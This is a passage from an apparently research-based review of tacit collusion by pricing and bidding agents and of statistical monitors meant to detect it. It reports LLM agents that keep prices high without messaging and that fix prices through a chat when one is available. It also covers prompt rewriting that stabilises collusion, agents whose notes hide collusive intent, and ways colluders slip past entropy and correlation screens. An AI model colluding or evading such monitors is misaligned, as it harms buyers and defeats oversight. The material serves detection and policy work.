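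Prices also stayed high when demand was random and when the two products differed in quality. They stayed high even when the agents were told to prefer profit now to profit later, which should have made collusion harder. The average price in 12 runs was $1.685, almost the same as without the instruction. With the instruction, the agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model consider it more.

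They repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, but average profit gives an index of only about 0.43. Two sellers that both charged a steady $1.79 would have scored about 0.89, so some runs must have had unequal, unstable or excessive prices. The newer agents still overcharged, but they often earned less from it than they could have.

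### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of reward and punishment by estimating how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. If the rival had charged 10 cents less, an agent with the first prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and an agent with the second prompt charged about 0.2 cents less. These reactions faded over several rounds.

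The reactions are in the direction expected of punishment, but they are small. A seller that cuts its price by 10 cents from a shared price of $1.80 for one round raises its profit in that round by about 9%. The average reaction under the first prompt would later erase less than half of that gain, too little to deter the cut. Reactions to larger cuts may be harsher than the average, however. Fish and colleagues measured reactions in ordinary play, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut.

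Fish and colleagues found better evidence in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To find out whether such sentences affected prices, they rewound the simulations to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its other notes. The agent then charged about 4 cents more than it originally had. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, it charged about 4 cents less. Erasing the notes can't explain the difference, since they did that in both cases.

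Fear of a price war therefore raises prices, at least a little. An agent may keep its price high because it expects retaliation from a rival that would never retaliate. Buyers still pay more in that case, but forcing the agent to cut its price might reveal no punishment.

### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself, but competing firms are likely to use different models and instructions, and may have different data. When Fish and colleagues gave one agent the first prompt and its rival the second, both still charged more than the competitive price. The second agent charged less and earned more, so a firm would have some reason to choose the second, more aggressive prompt.

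In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) examined several such differences using a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They used the same market and ran each condition 10 times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

Each agent's prompt gave its discount factor. Two agents with a factor of 0.95 settled at about $1.80, while two with a factor of zero settled at the competitive price of $1.47. A patient agent paired with an impatient one settled at $1.62. Patience raised prices here, whereas it made no difference in Fish and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is that an agent with a discount factor of zero gives no weight to future profit, while one with a stated preference for early profit can still value later profit, though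 the two teams also used different models.

Data access affects how often a seller notices that its rival has cut the price. Suppose a rival detects a cut with probability ρ. With a, b and c again standing for the profits from undercutting, colluding and competing, a seller in Keppo and colleagues' model will keep to the high price if

δ ≥ (a − b) / [(a − b) + ρ(b − c)].

In the task market, this minimum is 0.25 when the rival always notices, 0.40 when it notices half the time and about 0.77 when it notices one time in ten. In the experiment, one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could not, and the average price fell to about $1.58. Keppo and colleagues did not test a pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices, so it is unclear whether the unequal access or the missing data itself lowered the price.

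Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learner. Prices ended up 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner's policy was frozen and 8% above when it kept learning. They conclude that the two algorithms cannot read each other's signals. But the Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, and Calvano and colleagues found that collusion mostly collapses even between Q-learners when they are paired with new partners. The unfamiliar partner may therefore explain the result just as well as the difference in algorithm does. A thousand rounds is also very little time for a Q-learner to adapt.

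Differences in model size had almost no effect on the price agents reached. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter agent reached a price of about $1.78, although they took more than twice as long as two large agents. The larger agent kept its price fairly steady, and the smaller one gradually adjusted its price to match.

Adding sellers did more to lower prices, but the published percentages understate how much overcharging remained. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table recalculates both benchmarks from the same demand formula.

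| Sellers | Price reached by the agents | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Collusion Index (price version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.26 |

Three agents reached the monopoly price, perhaps partly because it is a round number. Prices in the five-agent markets never settled, and the figure reported for them is the lowest price in the final round, averaged over the runs. Keppo and colleagues report that this figure is only 3% above the competitive level, but it is about 15% above the correct benchmark for five sellers.

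The choice of measure matters even more in Keppo and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI. Two patient agents charged about $2.31, well above the monopoly price. The average fell to $2.00 when one agent was impatient and to $2.09 when one had less data. They read this as further evidence that differences between agents weaken collusion, but the differences probably increased the sellers' profits. Two sellers at $2.31 drive away so many customers that their profit-based Collusion Index is only about 0.14, whereas two sellers at $2.00 would score about 0.96.

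### Four companies' models in one market

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested models from four companies in a market with four sellers. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, all from the cheapest tier and with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 rounds each, and the agents could not communicate.

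When all four sellers ran the same model, the Collusion Index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's score was negative because its agents charged an average of $2.62, far above the monopoly price of $2.05, and lost customers. Similarly, in four of the 20 Gemini markets, all four sellers opened at $3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned by competing. A monitor that tracked only profits would miss some of the markets where buyers were worst off.

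Mixing the models did not reliably lower the index. It averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together scored 0.92, more than either did alone. Claude and DeepSeek together scored 0.33, less than the average of their separate scores. The market with all four models scored only 0.02, but that drop is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

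Much of this depends on each model's opening price and when it stops changing its price. Gemini always opened at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Both then followed their rivals' prices down for about 30 rounds and largely stopped. They responded to a new undercut with a price cut about half the time in those early rounds, but only about one time in five later. Their rivals could therefore price a few cents lower and take more of the customers, which is why Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets even though it did so much to raise prices.

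These agents kept prices high mostly because they stopped reacting. This behavior fits poorly with the definition of collusion as a scheme of reward and punishment. It also means a test for retaliation could give different results in round 20 and round 150.

Keppo and colleagues treat variety among algorithms as a possible safeguard, but Lee's results make it hard to rely on. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that, in a market where sellers choose quantities, models from different companies colluded about as much as copies of one model. Whether variety helps seems to depend on which models are in the market. A separate problem is that agents from firms using the same underlying model may act alike without reacting to each other.

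### Changing the instructions

Since wording has such a large effect, one possible remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, the average price for two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04. That is far below the competitive price and only 4 cents above cost. Few firms would voluntarily use an instruction that makes their agents give up nearly all their profit. The instruction also may not work everywhere. Lee reports that a similar prohibition failed to reduce collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiments.

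Firms may adjust their prompts to raise profit. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) automated this process. Two agents competed as sellers in several simulated markets under a shared set of instructions, which was initially blank. A language model then reviewed the full records and rewrote the instructions, and the agents played again. After three rounds of rewriting, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit.

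Total profit did not change significantly. The agents were already charging more than the competitive price before their instructions were rewritten, so the rewriting mainly made their collusion more stable and more even. The final instructions were to keep steady discounts relative to each other and avoid identical prices. These instructions also worked in markets with different demand that were not used in the rewriting.

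Tian calls the result tacit because the agents exchanged no messages and the rewriting model was told not to use the instructions to share secrets. But that model had access to both sellers' records and private notes, and wrote one strategy for both. Two real competitors using such a service would in effect share a pricing consultant. The experiment does not show whether each firm would arrive at the same strategy if it optimised its own prompt using only its own data.

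### Bidding for tasks

Results from pricing experiments apply only partly to task markets. A shopper usually knows what a product is, but a buyer of work often cannot judge its quality until it is done. Buyers of work therefore consider an agent's reputation as well as its bid, and the lowest bid may lose.

Reputation changes the competitive benchmark. Suppose one of the two agents in the task market has a good record, and the buyer will pay it up to $1.50 more than a newcomer for the same task. The established agent can bid $4 and win even if the newcomer bids $3. If it bids $6, it loses to a bid of $4. Its best choice is $4, and it wins every task without any collusion. A monitor that ignored reputation would use $3 as the competitive price, so the agent would appear to be overcharging while the buyer repeatedly turned down a cheaper offer.

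Reputation also gives agents a reason to raise their bids over time. A newcomer may bid low to build a record and charge more later. This rise in prices can look like two agents learning to collude.

*Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (2025) simulates a labour market in which language-model agents compete for jobs and build up skills and reputations. Wages fell in some of its experiments. Tacit collusion among the agents would keep wages up, so the fall is not evidence of collusion, but it does not rule it out either, because the agents' costs may have fallen further. If the cost of a task drops from $3 to $1 while the winning bid drops from $6 to $5, the agent's margin grows from $3 to $4.

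The clearest evidence of tacit collusion among language-model bidders comes from a simpler setting. In March 2024, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Unlike bidders in a task market, the agents were buyers, so colluding meant bidding low. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit.

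The agents again had no message channel, and the wording of the prompt again made a large difference. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often bid close to the item's full value and earned almost nothing. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits bid well below full value, and each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. If both had bid almost nothing and shared the wins, each would have earned 50%, so the Collusion Index is about 0.23. These agents did collude, but only modestly, and the market had no differences in quality or reputation.

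### When agents can talk

Sellers could not send messages in the experiments by Fish, Keppo or Lee and their colleagues, so the results bear directly on tacit collusion. In other studies, agents can communicate, and they often form an ordinary cartel. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, each agent in a simulated market had the goal of maximising its own profit and could use a chat. Models from every major developer used the chat to fix prices, although nobody had suggested it. One seller proposed that they all ask for 63 in the next cycle and not undercut each other.

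*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, the source of the earlier example of a one-cent price signal, more directly compares markets with and without messaging between sellers. In a double auction, sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, so results from markets with a chat channel probably overstate how much agents would collude without one.

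A channel does not guarantee that agents will carry out what they agree. *Colosseum* (2026) studies agents that are supposed to divide up work for the benefit of a whole group, and gives some of them a secret channel through which they could favour themselves. These agents often planned to collude but then did not act on the plan, so a monitor that read only their messages would report collusion that never took place. A monitor that reads agents' notes can also miss collusion. In Lee's experiments, words such as "collude" and "collusion" appeared in only 0.1% of the GPT agents' notes, even though four GPT agents together charged more than a monopolist would have.

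## Entropy of one agent's actions

When an agent's messages and notes reveal little, a monitor can still measure how predictable its bids are. Colluding agents might settle on a fixed high price while competing agents keep adjusting theirs, in which case an unusually predictable agent would deserve a closer look. The test needs only one agent's price history and no estimate of the competitive price. The idea is older than pricing software, and most of the evidence for it comes from human cartels.

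### Measuring unpredictability

Behavioural entropy is the Shannon entropy of an agent's actions. If the agent makes bid x in a share p(x) of rounds, its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over every bid it makes. An agent that always makes the same bid has an entropy of zero. One that uses four prices equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it charges one price 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, its entropy is only about 0.24 bits.

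Normalised entropy divides this by the largest value possible with k available prices:

H(X) / log₂ k.

The two agents score 1 and 0.12 if the monitor counts four prices as available. If it counted 15, the agent that uses four prices equally often would score 0.51 instead of 1.

Conditional entropy is the unpredictability that remains once the monitor knows something else, such as the cost of the task. If Y is that other quantity, then

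H(X | Y) = Σ p(y) H(X | Y = y).

The monitor computes the entropy of the bids separately for each value of Y, then averages the results, weighting each by how often that value occurs.

The entropy rate applies this to the agent's own past. It is the unpredictability of the next bid once all the earlier ones are known:

h = lim H(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁, …, Xₜ₋ₙ) as n grows.

An agent that alternates between $3 and $6 has an entropy of 1 bit but an entropy rate of zero, because each bid determines the next. An agent that repeats its last bid nine times in ten and switches to the other price one time in ten also has an entropy of 1 bit, but its entropy rate is 0.47 bits.

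For many trained agents, the entropy rate is zero whether they compete or collude. If two agents have stopped learning, follow deterministic rules and remember a limited number of rounds, then in an unchanging market they must eventually return to a situation they have already faced. From then on, they repeat the same sequence of actions.

### Why colluders might hold their prices still

A fixed price is the easiest for colluders to follow without discussing it, and any departure from it stands out. If prices moved with each seller's private costs, rivals could not tell whether a price cut reflected lower costs or cheating.

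*Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) formalizes this reasoning. Each seller's cost changes at random every round, and only that seller knows it. Under competition, a seller's price rises with its cost. Colluders would like to keep some of this responsiveness, because it gives the work to the seller with the lowest cost, but they would have to trust each other to be honest about their costs.

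For example, in the task market, suppose each agent's cost is $1 or $2 with equal probability, and that agents may bid $5.99 as well as $6. If agents bid $5.99 when their cost is $1 and $6 when it is $2, the task would always go to the agent with the lower cost when their costs differ. Each agent would earn about 12 cents more per round on average than if both always bid $6. But an agent with a cost of $2 would earn about $1 on average by bidding $6 and about $3 by bidding $5.99, so it would bid $5.99 too. To deter this, the agents would have to follow low bids with price wars that cost far more than 12 cents.

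Athey and colleagues show that no collusive scheme in which prices always rise with cost can earn sellers more than ordinary competition. If sellers are patient, and costs follow a log-concave distribution (a class that includes the uniform and the normal), the best scheme is for every seller to charge the most that buyers will pay, whatever its own cost. The result covers only schemes that treat sellers symmetrically, so it does not apply to sellers who take turns.

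The prediction that collusion produces steady prices weakens under other assumptions. Impatient sellers in the same model do best with a few price steps, which let a seller with unusually low costs cut its price without provoking retaliation. *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey, 2004) finds that a rigid price is best when each seller's cost never changes, but that some response to cost is better when costs persist only partly. *Collusion, Fluctuating Demand, and Price Rigidity* (Hanazono and Yang, 2007) finds rigid prices when sellers have poor private information about demand.

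### Evidence from human cartels

Investigators usually measure the steadiness of prices by their standard deviation or coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) proposed the best-known screen of this kind. It compared weekly perch prices before and after the 1988 collapse of a bid-rigging conspiracy among suppliers of frozen fish to a US military purchasing centre in Philadelphia.

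| Perch, per pound | During collusion | After the collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $3.54 | $2.97 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | $0.078 | $0.283 | +263% |
| Coefficient of variation of price | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |
| Standard deviation of cost | $0.114 | $0.173 | +52% |

The price level changed modestly, but price variability more than tripled. Costs also became more variable, though by much less, and prices began to follow them more closely. If prices were normally distributed and the monitor sorted them into narrow bins, the larger standard deviation would add about 1.9 bits of entropy.

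This striking contrast comes from only one product and one explicit cartel. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the screen to more than 260 petrol stations in Louisville between 1996 and 2002, and found no neighbouring stations with high and unusually steady prices. The most variable station's coefficient of variation was only about one and a half times that of the steadiest, compared with a more than fourfold difference in the perch case. They could not tell whether the stations were competing or the screen had missed collusion, and they doubted that screening was a good use of enforcement resources. A US Justice Department unit that looked for identical bids in the 1970s had found no conspiracies in six years.

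Bid-rigging cases provide more support, though for a different measure. Imhof (2017) found that bids in a Swiss cartel varied less and covered a narrower range. According to *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021), rigging cut the variance of bids by a factor of about two in Swiss cartels and three in Italian and Japanese ones. These figures describe how close different firms' bids are in the same tender. They do not show that each firm's own bids have low entropy, because one firm's bids could vary a lot from tender to tender while staying close to its partners' bids.

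Researchers have used entropy to study Libor, an interest-rate benchmark that averaged banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow. Authorities fined several banks for manipulating it. *A permutation Information Theory tour through different interest rate maturities* (2015) argues that manipulation adds a deterministic element to a series that should otherwise look random. Fernández Bariviera, Guercio and colleagues (2015) tested this with permutation entropy in *The (in)visible hand in the Libor market*. They classified each run of four daily values by which of the 24 possible orders from lowest to highest it followed, then calculated the normalised entropy of those orders. Between 1999 and 2014, Libor averaged about 0.67, while three other British interest rates averaged between 0.87 and 0.94. When they shuffled the daily values, the entropy rose close to 1, so the low score came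 from the order of the values, not from how often each one occurred.

The timing fits manipulation only loosely. In a companion analysis, *Data manipulation detection via permutation information theory quantifiers*, Fernández Bariviera, Guercio and Martinez (2015) found that Libor's entropy was lowest in a window from February 2010 to January 2012, well after the press first raised doubts in May 2008. They also report a marked change in the repo rate, another benchmark calculated from banks' estimates, but not in the two rates based on actual transactions, so the method of calculation may explain part of the fall in Libor's entropy. They recommend entropy only as an early warning, because statistics alone cannot establish manipulation.

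### Comparing bids with costs

In the task market with a constant cost of $1, two competing agents bid $3 in every round and two colluding agents bid $6 in every round. Each agent's entropy, normalised entropy and entropy rate are zero, so these measures cannot distinguish the colluding agents from the competing ones, even with more data. Entropy depends on how often an agent makes each bid, not on how high the bids are.

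Changes in cost can separate the pairs. Suppose that the task costs both agents $1 in half the rounds and $5 in the other half, and that everyone can see which. Competitors bid $3 when the cost is $1 and $6 when it is $5, because $6 is then the only equilibrium bid. Colluders bid $6 throughout. The useful quantity is the entropy of the bids minus their conditional entropy given cost, H(X) − H(X | cost), which is the number of bits of variation that cost accounts for. (It is an example of mutual information, which also measures dependence between two agents.)

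| Agents | Cost | Bids | Entropy | Entropy given cost | Bits explained by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | Always $1 | $3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colluding | Always $1 | $6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competing | $1 or $5 | $3 or $6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colluding | $1 or $5 | $6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competing | $1 or $1.90 | $3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional entropy is zero in every row, so it does not distinguish the pairs on its own. A monitor that flagged low conditional entropy would also flag competitors that respond to costs as they should.

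In the last row of the table, competitors have only three bids to choose from and keep bidding $3 at any cost from $1 to just under $2, so their bids can be as rigid as colluders' when costs change slightly. A monitor should therefore compare an agent's bids with those a competitor would make given the same cost changes and the same list of prices. That requires a model of the market, which the variance screen was supposed to avoid.

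The perch data fit this logic. The standard deviation of price was about two-thirds that of cost under collusion and about 1.6 times that of cost after the collapse. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues also cite a model by Harrington and Chen in which a cartel passes on part of each cost change to avoid making its customers suspicious. Such a cartel would score between the competing and colluding agents in the table.

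Real agents respond to costs less neatly than these. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020) warns that tests which assume perfect equilibrium behaviour generally produce too many false positives, and proposes a test that allows for imperfect play. A learning agent may need many rounds to react to a new cost. An agent that never reacts may be colluding, or it may lack access to cost data.

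### Estimating entropy from a price trace

A monitor never sees the true shares p(x), only how often each bid occurred in a limited record. Using these frequencies in the formula makes agents look more predictable than they are. Take an agent that chooses between $3 and $6 by tossing a coin, which has a true entropy of 1 bit. After two rounds the estimate is 0 if the bids match and 1 if they differ, so it averages only half a bit. In longer records the average shortfall is approximately

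(k − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where k is the number of prices the agent uses and N the number of rounds. With 15 prices this is about 0.2 bits after 50 rounds and 0.01 bits after 1,000.

Conditional entropy and the entropy rate need much more data, because the monitor must estimate a separate distribution for every situation. If each of the 225 situations in Calvano and colleagues' market occurred only once in the record, the estimated conditional entropy would be zero for any agent, even one that priced at random. A screen for low entropy would then flag sellers mainly for having short records. Comparing agents over equally long records reduces this problem. Shuffling an agent's own bids also helps, because the shuffled series shows how predictable the agent would look if the order of its bids carried no information.

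The monitor also has to decide which prices count as the same. An agent that switches at random between $5.99 and $6.00 has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as one that switches between $3 and $6. Rounding to the nearest dollar reduces the first agent's entropy to zero. The standard deviation distinguishes the two agents, at half a cent and $1.50, so it is useful alongside entropy. Permutation entropy needs no bins but doesn't capture the size of price changes. It also handles unchanged prices badly. Fernández Bariviera and colleagues' method puts tied values in a fixed order, which is harmless when ties are rare but makes a flat series look perfectly predictable. Prices that an agent leaves unchanged would produce ties constantly.

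Window length can also change the result. The lowest entropy for Libor was 0.20 in the analysis with 300-day windows and 0.39 in the one with 500-day windows. Short windows give more biased estimates, while long ones can mix different kinds of behaviour. Suppose two agents compete at $3 for 500 rounds and then collude at $6 for the next 500. Each agent's entropy is zero within either half but 1 bit over the whole record, so the switch to collusion makes the agents look less predictable.

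Exploration can affect an agent's entropy more than anything else does. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, fading exploration alone would cut an agent's entropy from about 3.3 bits after 100,000 rounds to 0.2 bits after a million, even if its preferred price had never changed. A monitor could mistake this drop for the start of collusion.

The policy queries that Eschenbaum and Meylahn study avoid this noise. But a deterministic policy has zero entropy given the state, whether it is competitive or collusive, so the monitor would learn more from the actions themselves.

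The entropy of a language model's actions depends on its sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model chooses $6 with a probability of 90% and $4 with a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the price is a single choice, the same model with the same instructions chooses $6 about 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, for an entropy of about 0.10 bits, and 75% of the time at a temperature of 2, for about 0.81 bits. A monitor comparing two language-model agents therefore needs to know their temperatures or be able to run both at the same one.

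### Steady competitors and erratic colluders

Changing a price can cost money, for instance when staff have to relabel shelves. These expenses, which economists call menu costs, give a competitive seller a reason to keep its price until conditions have changed enough to justify a new one. Software makes repricing much cheaper, so menu costs are a less plausible explanation for an automated seller's steady prices, although customers may still dislike frequent changes. In Louisville, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues noticed that oil companies set prices centrally for some stations while local owners set them for others, which could also cause steady prices.

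Price-matching rules can also produce low entropy. An agent that copies its rival's last bid has almost the same entropy as its rival. Two such agents that start at the same price never change it, whether that price is $3 or $6.

Learning agents also become steady simply because they finish learning. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learners can become locked into a high price once exploration ends. Their agents start with every Q-value at zero and explore by choosing prices with higher estimated values more often. With some probability, all of them charge the high price in every exploratory round. They then never learn what undercutting would earn, so they keep the high price permanently. The proof requires only that the price be profitable, so it applies equally to the competitive price, and the bids have zero entropy in both cases.

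High entropy doesn't prove competition either, though competition often produces it. Sellers may undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price and the cycle repeats. If the cycle is regular, prices have high entropy but a low entropy rate. Where some customers shop around and others don't, competing sellers may randomise their prices because rivals could easily undercut a predictable price. This raises both entropy and the entropy rate. *Multimarket Contact, Merger, and Airline Collusion* (2024) notes that variable air fares can reflect price discrimination (charging different customers different prices), and that seasonal demand also affects how rigid prices appear.

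Colluders' prices can also vary, because bad luck can set off price wars, as in the market where each firm sees only its own sales. A monitor that compares sellers in different markets may therefore flag a competitive market with steady prices and miss a collusive one with volatile prices.

### Tests on learning agents

No published study appears to have compared the entropy of competing and colluding agents' actions and reported how well it distinguishes them. Some studies build price similarity into their definition of collusion, so their results cannot be used to test whether entropy distinguishes the two. Keppo and colleagues use convergence to stable prices as one of two criteria for a collusive outcome. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a large gap between two agents' prices as evidence that they are acting independently, and measures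 collusion only when the gap is small.

The closest test of price rigidity is *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025). Two Q-learning agents sold identical products in a market where demand was high or low with equal probability, and they saw the level of demand before setting prices. Patient agents mostly learned to charge the same high price in both cases. They punished price cuts effectively, and undercutting was unprofitable at either level of demand. This resembles the rigid collusion in Athey and colleagues' theory, although the agents faced demand shocks they could both see, not private cost shocks.

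Agents with medium patience instead learned to charge less when demand was high, which is when undercutting is most tempting. Their prices were close to the competitive price at high demand and relatively high at low demand. The patient agents' rigidity also depended on the experiment's design. When Ye let the agents remember past demand, they still colluded, but their usual pricing pattern changed.

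In this market, competition between sellers of identical products pushes the price down to cost whatever the level of demand, so competitors would have an entropy close to zero. Patient colluders with one rigid price would also have zero entropy. Colluders with medium patience would have about 1 bit if they used one price for each level of demand, so a screen for low entropy would flag the competitors and clear these colluders.

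Calvano and colleagues' results suggest the same reversal. Their agents without memory more or less competed. An agent with no memory faces only one situation, so once exploration ends it charges a single price and has zero entropy. The agents with memory colluded, but some settled into a short repeating cycle of prices, which has positive entropy. Calvano and colleagues did not set out to test this, so the reversal is an inference from their findings, but it involves the same learning method in the same market.

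Douglas and colleagues found that bandit learners that kept choosing at random competed in the long run, while deterministic ones colluded. The randomness in their study affected what the agents learned, so the result does not show that a monitor can infer collusion from low entropy in the actions of agents that have already finished learning.

Entropy would also miss the colluders in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, since each makes every bid as often as a competitive bidder would. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, recommends that shared marketplaces monitor the whole population of agents for synchronised price moves and bids that reinforce each other.

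## Dependence between agents' bids

A monitor can detect collusion by comparing agents' bids with each other, even when each agent's bids look competitive on their own. The monitor looks for coupling, which is dependence between agents' bids that public information does not explain. But agents that use the same software or have the same owner also make correlated bids, and this innocent correlation can be very strong.

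### Measuring dependence

Mutual information is the number of bits that one agent's bid reveals about another's. If p(x, y) is the share of rounds in which the first agent bids x and the second bids y, then

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The mutual information between two agents' bids, X and Y, is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H(X) and H(Y) are the entropies of the individual bids and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Suppose two agents each bid $3 half the time and $6 half the time. If they bid independently, their mutual information is zero. If their bids always match, it is 1 bit, and if they match in nine rounds out of ten, it is 0.53 bits.

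*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) proposes mutual information as a sign of collusion in games that forbid players to cooperate. In markets, a test for dependence will miss the simplest kind of collusion. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either agent's bids, so it is zero when two agents both bid $6 in every round.

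It can also flag honest agents. In the earlier example where the cost of the task varies between $1 and $5, the competitors' bids rise and fall together, so their mutual information is 1 bit although neither pays any attention to the other. Conditional mutual information removes the effect of a common cause Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(z) I(X; Y | Z = z).

As with conditional entropy, the monitor averages over the possible costs. For these competitors the result is zero, because neither agent's bid varies once the cost is fixed. If the bids matched but no public information explained the match, the result would still be 1 bit.

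A monitor should condition only on information that existed before the agents bid, because conditioning on the outcome can make independent bids look dependent. For example, two agents might each bid $3 or $6 independently and with equal probability. In rounds where the winning bid was $3, an agent that bid $6 always faced a rival at $3, so the bids in those rounds have a correlation of −0.5.

Estimating mutual information also takes a lot of data, because short records make independent agents look coupled. If both agents use k prices over N rounds, the average error is about (k − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits. With 15 prices and 1,000 rounds, two independent agents appear to share about 0.14 bits. The monitor can estimate this error by shuffling one agent's bids among rounds with the same cost and recalculating the mutual information.

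Residual correlation needs less data. The monitor uses a regression to predict each agent's bid from public information such as cost and demand, subtracts the prediction and correlates what is left. If two agents tend to bid above their predictions in the same rounds, the correlation is positive. However, correlation captures only linear relationships. Suppose one agent bids $3, $4 or $5 equally often, and its rival bids $4 whenever the first agent does and $6 otherwise. The first agent's bid determines the rival's, and the mutual information between their bids is 0.92 bits, but their correlation is zero.

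### When colluders follow costs

Removing common causes can also remove the evidence of collusion. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) applied a residual correlation test to a proven cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino. From 1999 to 2005, the firms met every week to share out contracts, and by the most cautious estimate they raised prices by about 45%. The paper used a regression to predict each firm's bid from its own and its rivals' distances to the site and backlogs of work. It then checked every pair of firms for correlation in the residuals, using Bajari and Ye's method.

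The test flagged only 17 of 103 pairs during the cartel and 4 of 47 after it collapsed, so it flagged colluders only about twice as often as competitors. Imhof and colleagues attribute this to how the cartel chose its winners. The cartel mostly gave contracts to firms close to the site, and the losers had to submit higher bids they could justify from the tender documents. The bids therefore followed costs much as competitive bids would.

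A companion test checks whether two firms' bids respond to costs in the same way, as they should under competition. It did worse, flagging more pairs after the cartel (54%) than during it (33%). The data include only 40 tenders from after the collapse, so the later figures are rough. The Ticino firms could also adjust their bids at weekly meetings, which tacit colluders do not have. But software agents that see each other's costs might be able to make similar adjustments without meeting.

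### Agents that share software

Competing firms may also buy their bidding software from the same supplier. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied 52 large batteries that sell power in Australia's national electricity market and linked 42 of them to a software provider. In July 2025, the market operator began publishing more data on how much energy the batteries were storing. After that, bid price levels for batteries in the same region had an average correlation of 0.37 if they shared a provider and 0.23 if they did not. For the timing of bid revisions, the average correlations were 0.35 and 0.04.

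These correlations do not control for public information, but the gap between the two groups is informative because both faced the same regional market. The timing correlation among batteries that shared a provider was only 0.22 before the operator published the extra data, and the publication increased it.

Eschenbaum shows that this can happen even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately, because it turns one forecast of scarcity into similar bids for all its customers. To test whether the software also limited competition between its customers, he took battery bids that were just too high to win and recalculated the market outcome with lower bids. He compared the profit that the battery's owner would have gained with the profit that other owners using the same provider would have lost. The conduct parameter λ is the weight on those other owners' profits that would make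 the actual bid worthwhile. If lowering a bid would earn the owner $100 and cost the others $150, keeping it high makes sense only if λ is at least two-thirds.

In the evening peak, the estimate of λ was close to 1 when a provider ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30% there was no sign of such restraint. In the same calculation, none of 500 matched groups of batteries from other providers explained the bids as well. The estimated cost to consumers is about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year. This evidence is much stronger than correlation, but few monitors have all three things it requires: every bid, a replica of the market's clearing rules and an estimate of what stored energy is worth to each battery.

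### Competitive records, lower revenue

In the battery market, the suspicious bids were individually too high. The colluders in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* can't be detected that way, because each bids any given amount as often as a competitor would. In the paper's auction, the highest bidder wins and pays that bid, so colluders want the highest bid to be low. Public information explains part of each bid. The remaining parts are independent across bidders under competition, but move together under collusion.

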